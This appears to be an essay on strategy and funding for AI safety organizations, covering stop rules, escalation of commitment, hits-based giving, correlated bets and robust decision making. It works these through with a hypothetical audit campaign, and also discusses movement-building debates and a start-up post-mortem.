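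An attack also hurts groups that had no part in it. In April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* relays reports that he had posted 34 messages in the online chat of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, but it still had to answer for someone it didn't control. In July, a judge set a date for the man's preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). It would be unfair to blame a theory of strategy for one man's alleged crime.

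Careless words can do similar harm. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, parted ways with its new director of public engagement after about two weeks, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would want to shut down AI development.

### The case against a movement

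Lawful campaigning can also backfire on other groups. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht urged funders to keep away from popular campaigns.

He thought such campaigns would discredit support that already exists. In his view, senators rejected the moratorium on state AI laws partly because they believed the public opposition was genuine. If safety funders had organized that opposition, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it as astroturf, a paid imitation of a grassroots movement.

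He also expected other causes to take over the movement. Good AI policy changes as the technology does, but a crowd needs a simple demand and tends to see any change to it as betrayal. Supporters also can't see the risk of extinction fall, as they could see road deaths fall after a seatbelt law. People who joined because they fear for their jobs or dislike technology companies might therefore end up setting the agenda.

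Finally, Leicht feared guilt by association. Research on other movements suggests that radicals can help moderates, provided the public can tell them apart. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* gives the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked the tactic, but it drew attention to home insulation, and moderate groups then won policy changes. Leicht doubted that AI safety could keep radicals and moderates separate, because the same funders are likely to pay for both.

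Organizers answer that sympathetic politicians can't act alone. PauseAI's *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* recounts how a member of the European Parliament told the group that she agreed with it but couldn't act without public support. The organizers take seriously the danger that people with other priorities will take over the movement. In the discussion of the post, a director of PauseAI's Australian branch estimated that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints. The branch keeps returning to extinction when it talks to politicians, and others in PauseAI rely on a fixed demand and train volunteers to spot attempts to divert them. In one meeting, a volunteer who had worked on climate change saw within minutes how companies could use proposed ethical investment guidelines for greenwashing.

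These replies deal with the takeover better than with the astroturfing. People who are already concerned can still need help to act, so Leicht wasn't quite right to tell one critic that a genuine movement wouldn't need anyone to build it. Another volunteer in the Australian branch, for example, spent about six hours writing a first email to a politician, and the branch now gives newcomers a sample to copy. Leicht's alternative is a set of narrow groups that each represent a real constituency, such as artists worried about copyright, but opponents could call those astroturf too if safety funders paid for them.

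Events since then haven't settled the argument. Seven months after the attack on Altman's home, 26 House members formed an AI safety caucus, but nobody knows whether more would have joined without the attack. The Audit Campaign can easily follow Leicht's advice because insurers and security experts have their own reasons to want audits. The campaign should let them speak for themselves and ask them to pay their own costs.

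### Why people carry on

An organization can also do harm by continuing a project for too long. Adner and Levinthal described managers who kept giving doomed projects more time. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course of action because you chose it.

In the classic experiment, *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students played a company's finance executive. Half chose which of two divisions should get $10 million for research, and the others read that an earlier executive had chosen. All of them then learned that the chosen division had done either well or badly over the next five years, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave the chosen division between $8 million and $9.5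 million.

Later evidence for escalation is weaker than the experiment's fame suggests. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) reports a replication with 365 people, who showed no escalation and invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw. People probably escalate in some situations, but a board shouldn't assume that everyone who wants to continue is fooling themselves.

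The usual remedy is to let somebody else make the later decision. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon) found conditional support for this in a working organization. But *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) found that people who had not started a project but already favored it reinvested about as much as those who had started it. So a lifelong supporter of AI audits would be a poor choice to decide whether the Audit Campaign should stop, even if she has never met its staff.

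People may also have a good reason to persist. In three experiments with 3,888 participants, observers entrusted 29% more money to decision-makers who had escalated than to those who hadn't, and the escalators were in fact more trustworthy. An insurer might also prefer to work with a group that doesn't give up easily. The Audit Campaign can limit the loss of trust from stopping by telling partners its stop rule before they join, so that they see stopping as keeping its word.

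### The hiding hand

A strict stop rule will sometimes end a project that would have succeeded. The economist Albert Hirschman gave a reason to worry about this in 1967, after studying eleven development projects financed by the World Bank. One was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh. Soon after it opened, the bamboo that supplied it flowered and died. The managers found other sources and began research on faster-growing plants. Hirschman thought that people underestimated both the difficulties of such projects and their own ingenuity, so the two errors roughly canceled out. If they had known the difficulties, they might never have started. He called this the "hiding hand", as though something had hidden the difficulties until it was too late to avoid them.

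In 2016 Bent Flyvbjerg and Cass Sunstein tested Hirschman's idea on 2,062 projects, including dams, railways and power plants. If he was right, a project's benefits should usually exceed the forecast by more than its costs do. This happened in only 22% of the projects. In the other 78%, unexpected benefits did not make up for the difficulties planners had missed. On average, costs ran about 40% over the estimates and benefits fell somewhat short.

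Critics, including the management scholar Lavagnon Ika, replied that Hirschman was describing how people solve problems under pressure, which nobody can detect by comparing totals with forecasts. They also thought the measure of benefits was too narrow because it could miss the skills and institutions a project leaves behind. Flyvbjerg answered that Hirschman had suggested the pattern might be a general principle, which ought to show up in a large sample. He is right about how common the pattern is, but to know whether ignorance helps on balance, we would also need to know about the projects that better-informed planners never started, and neither side can count those.

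Planners of long shots should also consider the size of the wins. Suppose that hidden difficulties lead to a gain in 22% of projects and a loss in 78%. Starting projects without knowing their difficulties then produces a net gain on average only if the typical gain is more than 78 ÷ 22, or about 3.5, times the typical loss. A stop rule that halves the losses lowers this threshold to about 1.8. Even if the rule also ends a quarter of the projects that would have succeeded, again at half the usual loss, the threshold is about 2.5. Hirschman's argument is therefore a reason to start some projects that look too hard, and acting on it is much safer if the organization has decided beforehand how to stop.

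### Coordinal

Coordinal Research was a start-up that tried to automate AI safety research. A researcher would ask it to repeat a published result with some change, and it would write the code, run the experiments and send back a report. Its founder thought that AI would speed up research whatever he did, and that it was therefore better for safety research to benefit early. In 2026 he published an unusually frank post-mortem.

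The founder began in late 2024 and raised $125,000 from investors in 2025. He found that more than half of such a sum goes to computing and contractors, and that the rest can't pay two San Francisco Bay Area salaries for more than six months. He also parted from two co-founders. In early 2026 he made a last push to improve his score on RE-Bench, a test of how well AI systems do research tasks, and to build a version of the product that anyone could use. He roughly tripled his average RE-Bench score in a month for about $30,000, but when a friend tried the product in mid-February, he couldn't work out the interface. The founder decided to stop unless someone funded him, and in April Coefficient Giving turned down his request for $1 million.

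This was a reasonable way to stop, because he set a condition and kept to it, but he didn't stop until about a year and a half after he started. The test with the friend took little effort, and he could have tried something like it much earlier, since a funder had told him in 2025 that the interface needed a lot of work. He writes that he rarely thought anything was ready to show, and that he should have worked on clear results such as the benchmark six to ten months sooner. Meanwhile, AI companies were building the same kind of tools, and Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, made an early piece of his software unnecessary.

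He also suspects that a grant too small for the job can do harm by keeping a founder working without giving him enough to finish. That is plausible, but one case can't establish it, and with a larger grant the project might still have failed and cost more. Newer AI models have already matched or beaten his benchmark scores. Coordinal at least got clear answers once it asked for them, unlike a project whose failure stays hidden.

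The Audit Campaign should test early whether outsiders will commit to anything, and check regularly whether a larger group is already doing the job. If a larger group is about to get an audit law through Congress, the law has become more likely to pass without the campaign, and the campaign probably adds less to its chances. The staff might then do more good by giving that group their draft bill.

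### A stop rule for the Audit Campaign

The board can start by listing what it might lose, who would bear each loss, and how much of each loss it will accept. This list covers the campaign's first stage, when all ten staff spend three months looking for a coalition.

| Possible loss | Who bears it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million, mostly staff time | donors | no further spending without a decision to continue |
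| a committee chair's goodwill | every group that needs her vote | no public attacks unless most of those groups agree |
| trust in audits | other auditors and the public | no claims about what an audit catches until the planted-fault test is done |
| partners' time and reputation | insurers and other members | they learn the stop rule before they sign |
| jobs | the ten staff | three months' pay held in reserve |

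The last two rows are easy to forget. When PauseAI disclosed that its money would last only until October, one commenter on its post asked how it was telling this to the volunteers who organize local chapters. Those volunteers were giving their time on the assumption that the central organization would still exist.

The board needs early signs of progress that are hard to fake, so the staff will ask ten organizations to support the audit bill publicly and contribute some money. If the first stage begins in early January 2027, the board can review progress on February 15 and make its decision on March 31.

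It also has to choose how many signatures are enough. Suppose each organization has a 70% chance of signing if a strong coalition is possible and a 30% chance if it isn't. As before, there is a 25% chance that one is possible, the second stage costs $5.5 million, and success is worth $18 million.

| Signatures required | Chance of continuing if a coalition is possible | Chance of continuing if it isn't | Value of the plan |
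|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99% | 35% | $1.1 million |
| 5 | 95% | 15% | $1.9 million |
| 6 | 85% | 5% | $2.0 million |
| 7 | 65% | 1% | $1.5 million |

Six is the best threshold, although five is almost as good. If the staff get only four signatures and persuade the board that four is close enough, they are in effect following the policy in the first row, which is worth about $0.8 million less. The table assumes that organizations decide independently. If they are waiting for one another, as the six legislators were, the staff should count a conditional promise only once its condition is met.

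The rule should name a day and an action: "On March 31, if fewer than six organizations have signed and paid, the campaign for the law ends." *Planning to deliberate thoroughly* (Doerflinger, 2017) draws on research suggesting that people are more likely to act at the critical moment if they have planned a specific action for it. Such plans work less well when circumstances change unpredictably, and for those cases Doerflinger proposes planning to deliberate thoroughly instead. So the board adds a second sentence to the rule: "If there is a serious AI accident, or if a larger group takes up the same bill, the board will meet within a week and may move the deadline once, by no more than a month."

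Finally, someone else has to apply the rule. The board might choose a retired budget official who has no strong opinion about AI and no friends on the staff. Friendships matter because, as *Vicarious entrapment* reports, people can escalate a commitment on behalf of someone they feel connected to. The official gets the same fee whatever she decides. On March 31 she counts the signatures, checks that the money has arrived, and writes to the board. The board can overrule her only if it sends donors her letter along with its own reasons.

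## Dividing the bets among organizations and funders

If too few organizations have signed by March 31, the Audit Campaign loses its only bet. A foundation that pays for twenty such campaigns loses one of twenty, and may still do well if another gets its law passed. So the two can plan differently, with somebody like the ranker choosing the foundation's grants and somebody like the builder running the campaign.

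### Hits-based giving

Karnofsky defended this kind of funding, which he called hits-based giving, in 2016, while running Open Philanthropy. He was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail, because he suspected a few enormous successes account for much of the good philanthropy does. In one of his examples, the philanthropist Katharine McCormick alone paid for crucial early research on the birth control pill.

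He argued that a foundation looking for hits can't insist on strong evidence or expert support, because an idea with both has probably found other funders already. He also thought very few people should make each decision, since a compromise among many tends to be sensible but rarely extraordinary. He admitted that such a foundation would look overconfident and badly informed, and might in fact be both.

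Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the foundation's current account of its practice, keeps the main idea but is more cautious. The foundation values a grant certain to prevent 500 deaths the same as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. But it suspects its estimates are more often too high than too low, as the optimizer's curse would predict, so it sometimes prefers a safer grant. Its staff forecast each grant's odds and check the forecasts later. Alexander Berger, who now runs the foundation, writes in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that he once expected the best grants to be either very safe or very risky, but has since found good ones in between, including some in policy advocacy.

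The foundation lists some impressive hits, including its early support for David Baker's work on protein design, which won a Nobel Prize in 2024, and for campaigns that got more than 2,700 companies to promise to stop using the worst cages for farm animals. It also lists failures, such as its advocacy for pandemic preparedness after COVID-19, which won little of the money it asked for. This is more candid than most funders are, but a list of examples doesn't show how many failures there were for each hit. The McCormick story is also subject to survivorship bias, because people rarely write books about heiresses who funded unproven research that came to nothing.

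A reader of *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* raised a harder objection. Investors can't lose more than they put in, but a grant can make a catastrophe more likely. Spreading the money over many grants doesn't help, because the setbacks add up along with the gains. Coefficient Giving does consider the worst plausible case before it makes a grant. It also once funded OpenAI. A commenter on its staff's recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, thinks that grant looks fairly terrible in hindsight.

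The foundation now has less time to consider such doubts. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), its spending on AI safety will pass $1 billion this year, up from $168 million in 2024. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator, and one $10 million grant took twelve days from the first conversation. Karnofsky would presumably approve of having so few decision-makers, but this also leaves fewer people who might notice that a grant could backfire.

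### Who compares and who commits

Karnofsky preferred a world in which individuals pursue the ideas that excite them and the better ideas attract more support as they show results. This suggests a division of labor in which the foundation compares expected values across many projects and each grantee commits to its own long shot.

Dividing the bets this way has clear advantages. An insurer won't sign up with a campaign whose staff reconsider every month whether something else has a higher expected value. A foundation can also see which jobs nobody is doing. Coefficient Giving's recruiters say they look for gaps, such as the lack of a credible scorecard for AI companies, and then find someone to start an organization to fill them. This is closer to the builder's work than the ranker's, and it takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications.

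Staff time also limits how well a foundation can compare projects. A reader of the recruitment post, who sometimes evaluates grants for another fund, named five groups that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. He asked why they still had room for more funding if grantmakers had so few places to send money. A foundation employee answered that some groups also want other funders, that some extra spending would do good but not enough, and that other requests were waiting for someone to read them.

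The main weakness of the arrangement is that grantees have reason to overstate their chances. Suppose one group would raise a law's chances of passing by four percentage points and says so, while another would raise them by two and claims six. A foundation that believes both funds the wrong one. Halving every estimate to allow for exaggeration doesn't help, because the foundation then compares two points with three. Losing the grant also gives the honest group a reason to exaggerate the next year.

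A foundation can receive overconfident proposals even if every applicant is honest, because it hears from the people who were confident enough to apply. INSEAD Knowledge's *Why Entrepreneurs Fail* describes the same effect among founders. People might judge new ventures correctly on average, with some guessing too high and others too low, but only those who think the odds are good will start one, so founders as a group are overconfident. Chicago Booth's *The Implications of Optimism* recommends that investors allow for an entrepreneur's optimism when they design the financing.

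A foundation could do this by estimating the final odds itself and asking the grantee to forecast only the next few steps. It can score a forecast that a senator will agree to a meeting by June, unlike a forecast that a law has a 5% chance of passing. If a group gives each of twenty such steps an 80% chance and completes only ten, it was almost certainly overconfident, since accurate forecasts would turn out that badly less than 1% of the time. The foundation should reward accuracy rather than the number of steps completed, or grantees will promise only easy ones.

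The funder should also hold back the later installments of a grant, because it has other uses for the money and will usually find stopping easier than the staff do.

### Bets that fail together

If a foundation makes twenty bets that each have a 5% chance, and they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Now suppose that all twenty depend on a single condition, such as a Congress willing to regulate AI, which has a 10% chance of holding. If it holds, each bet succeeds half the time. Each still has a 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% chance, but the chance of at least one success is

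0.1 × (1 − 0.5²⁰) ≈ 10%.

The grants in these two portfolios look the same when examined one at a time, and the expected number of successes is one in both. But the second portfolio produces no successes nine times out of ten, and about ten successes the tenth time.

Whether the correlation matters depends on how much a second success adds. If each success saves a different thousand people, the foundation can add up the expected values and ignore the correlation. A commenter on *Post on maximizing EV by diversifying* makes a similar point about projects whose returns depend only on their own funding. But if all twenty groups are seeking the same audit law, one success is enough. If the law is worth 100, the independent portfolio has an expected value of 64 and the correlated one has an expected value of 10.

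A foundation can improve a correlated portfolio without finding better projects by spreading its bets across separate conditions. If the twenty bets fall into four groups of five, and each group depends on a separate condition with its own 10% chance, the chance of at least one success rises from 10% to about 33%. With ten groups of two, it is 54%.

It can even make sense to choose a project that is less likely to succeed. Suppose nineteen bets already depend on Congress, and the foundation has money for one more. Another 5% bet that depends on Congress would raise the chance of at least one success by about one in ten million. An insurance project with only a 2% chance that doesn't depend on Congress would raise it by 1.8 percentage points. A staff member at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, writes in the comments on *Uncorrelated bets* that its climate team goes further and looks for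 bets that succeed when its others fail. Climate damage gets disproportionately worse as the world warms, so a success is worth most when the other bets have failed.

Besides depending on Congress, many AI safety groups get their money from the same few sources, and some of their donors hold most of their wealth in AI companies. *Most donors get risk wrong* points out that AI hardware and semiconductor stocks lost more than $1 trillion in value in July, and suggests that large donors should take less risk with their wealth and more with their grants. If such a fall made donors cut their giving, it could hurt many otherwise unrelated projects at once.

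Spreading money widely can also deprive a young field of the large, sustained funding it may need. FreakTakes' *Turning risk appetite into impact* recounts how Warren Weaver put about 80% of his division's budget at the Rockefeller Foundation into molecular biology for some two decades before Watson and Crick found the structure of DNA. In the first five years, many of the key experiments barely worked or never ran. Weaver's success is only one case, and he could concentrate his funding more safely because other funders were backing other sciences. A foundation that supplies much of a field's money can't rely on others to fund the approaches it passes over.

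### Robust decision making

All these calculations require probabilities, which a foundation may have no good way to estimate. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, developed robust decision making for such cases. The analyst uses a computer model to see how some possible strategies would turn out in thousands of different futures. She identifies the futures in which a strategy fails, looks for what they have in common, changes the strategy to cope with them, and runs the model again. She doesn't have to decide in advance how likely any future is. At the end, she can ask how likely the bad futures would have to be to change her choice, which is often easier to answer than how likely they are.

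One way to compare strategies is by regret, meaning the gap between what a strategy achieves in a given future and what the best available strategy would have achieved there. A cautious planner chooses the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. The table shows invented results for the Audit Campaign, with the regret in parentheses.

| Strategy | Congress does nothing | Congress wants a mild rule | Congress is ready for a strong law | Largest regret |
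|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign for the audit law | 0 (20) | 5 (25) | 50 (0) | 25 |
| Work on an insurance requirement | 20 (0) | 20 (10) | 20 (30) | 30 |
| Train auditors | 12 (8) | 30 (0) | 30 (20) | 20 |

Training auditors has the smallest maximum regret and is useful in every column. But trained auditors can't get a bill through Congress, so choosing by this rule means giving up the only strategy that could.

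The regret rule would choose the campaign if its result in the third future were worth more than 55, because the regret from missing it would then be large enough. A planner who only wants a tolerable result in every future, say at least 10, would reject the campaign even if the law were worth a million. Someone who agrees with MIRI that only a halt will prevent extinction should be very suspicious of this second rule, because a plan isn't usefully robust if it does tolerably well in every future except the one that matters.

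If the first two futures are equally likely, the campaign has a higher expected value than training auditors only if the third is more than about 48% likely. The board may have no idea whether that probability is 5% or 25%, but its members can probably agree that it's below 48%.

Regret also has an odd flaw, because an option the board doesn't want can change its choice among the others. Suppose someone proposes a shareholder campaign that would be worth 45 if Congress does nothing and 0 otherwise. Its largest regret is 50, so the board won't choose it. But 45 becomes the best result in the first column, which raises the largest regret from training auditors to 33. The figure for the insurance requirement stays at 30, so the board switches to that option.

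The staff could also start with one strategy and write down what would make them switch, much as Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare before they regulate. The staff might train auditors now and start campaigning once a committee chair endorses a strong law. But if every group waits for the same signal, nobody will have a coalition ready when the signal comes.

### The 2026 arguments for a portfolio

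Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks a common mistake in planning for advanced AI is to choose the plan that minimizes regret instead of the one that maximizes impact (*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, 2026). He wants the field as a whole to prepare for many futures while each person specializes. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he said that people can reasonably plan for AI to arrive either soon or late, but that they go wrong if they treat their date as certain and everyone else makes the same bet.

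In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, his own median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred. He defines transformative AI roughly as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that doubles the pace of science. He thinks a book takes about five years to have much influence, and he sees about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives before then, so writing one keeps about 80% of its value. If Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence held every year, the book would have only a (2/3)⁵ ≈ 13% chance of being in time. The two men would value the same project very differently, but a field with hundreds of people can have a few of them write books without settling who is right.

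It is harder to say how many organizations should work on each scenario. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) proposes weighting each scenario by its probability and by how much good people could do in it. Suppose AI has a 25% chance of arriving soon, and work aimed at that case does three times as much good as work aimed at a later arrival. Both scenarios then have a weight of 0.75 (0.25 × 3 and 0.75 × 1). If every doubling of effort on a scenario adds the same benefit, effort should be proportional to the weights, so half the field should work on the early case. If the work is equally effective in both cases, a quarter of the field should work on the early one.

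Ord suspects the field may already focus too much on AI arriving early. One reader of *Broad Timelines* replied that most people should still concentrate on early arrival, because it's easier to plan for a world that resembles today's, and because work done for an early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late. Another thought the field was hedging badly against early arrival, with too many people trying to solve alignment and too few trying to slow AI down. So even people who agree on having a portfolio disagree about what is in the current one. A funder could at least find out what is in it by asking its grantees which assumptions they depend on.

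*Playing in the dark* argues for a portfolio of bets because luck can hide skill. A strong poker professional's edge over a competent player is only about 5% of the money wagered, and luck outweighs skill until they have played roughly 100,000 hands. Humanity gets only one attempt with AI, so the essay concludes that nobody can tell from early results who is doing well. It recommends that the field fund many different bets, including some that sound wrong, and stop crowding into the same one.

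The soccer comparison is fair, given how many groups turned to Congress in the summer of 2026. But the essay goes too far when it says people can't tell when to change course. A bad result in the planted-fault test would be enough reason for the Audit Campaign to change its audit. And most ideas that sound wrong are wrong. The Future of Life Institute's *Portfolio approach to AI safety research* (2017) gives a more careful version of the same advice, which is to reject weak proposals first and then perhaps choose among the rest by lottery. A lottery would stop a few grantmakers with similar tastes from filling the portfolio with similar projects.

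In politics, one group's bet can also undermine another's. Leicht, in *The Flood*, accepts that no single organization or super PAC can cover the whole portfolio, so each has to choose its bets. But he worries that politicians who care about safety but disagree with the movement on another issue, such as copyright, will keep quiet for fear of attack ads. A funder that pays for both the ads and private conversations with these politicians may think it has two separate bets when one is undermining the other.

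The Audit Campaign can't diversify much with ten staff, but it can ask its main funder how many other grantees also need Congress to act. If nearly all of them do, the insurance requirement could be worth more to the funder than to the board, and the funder might fund work on it even if the campaign for the law ends in March.
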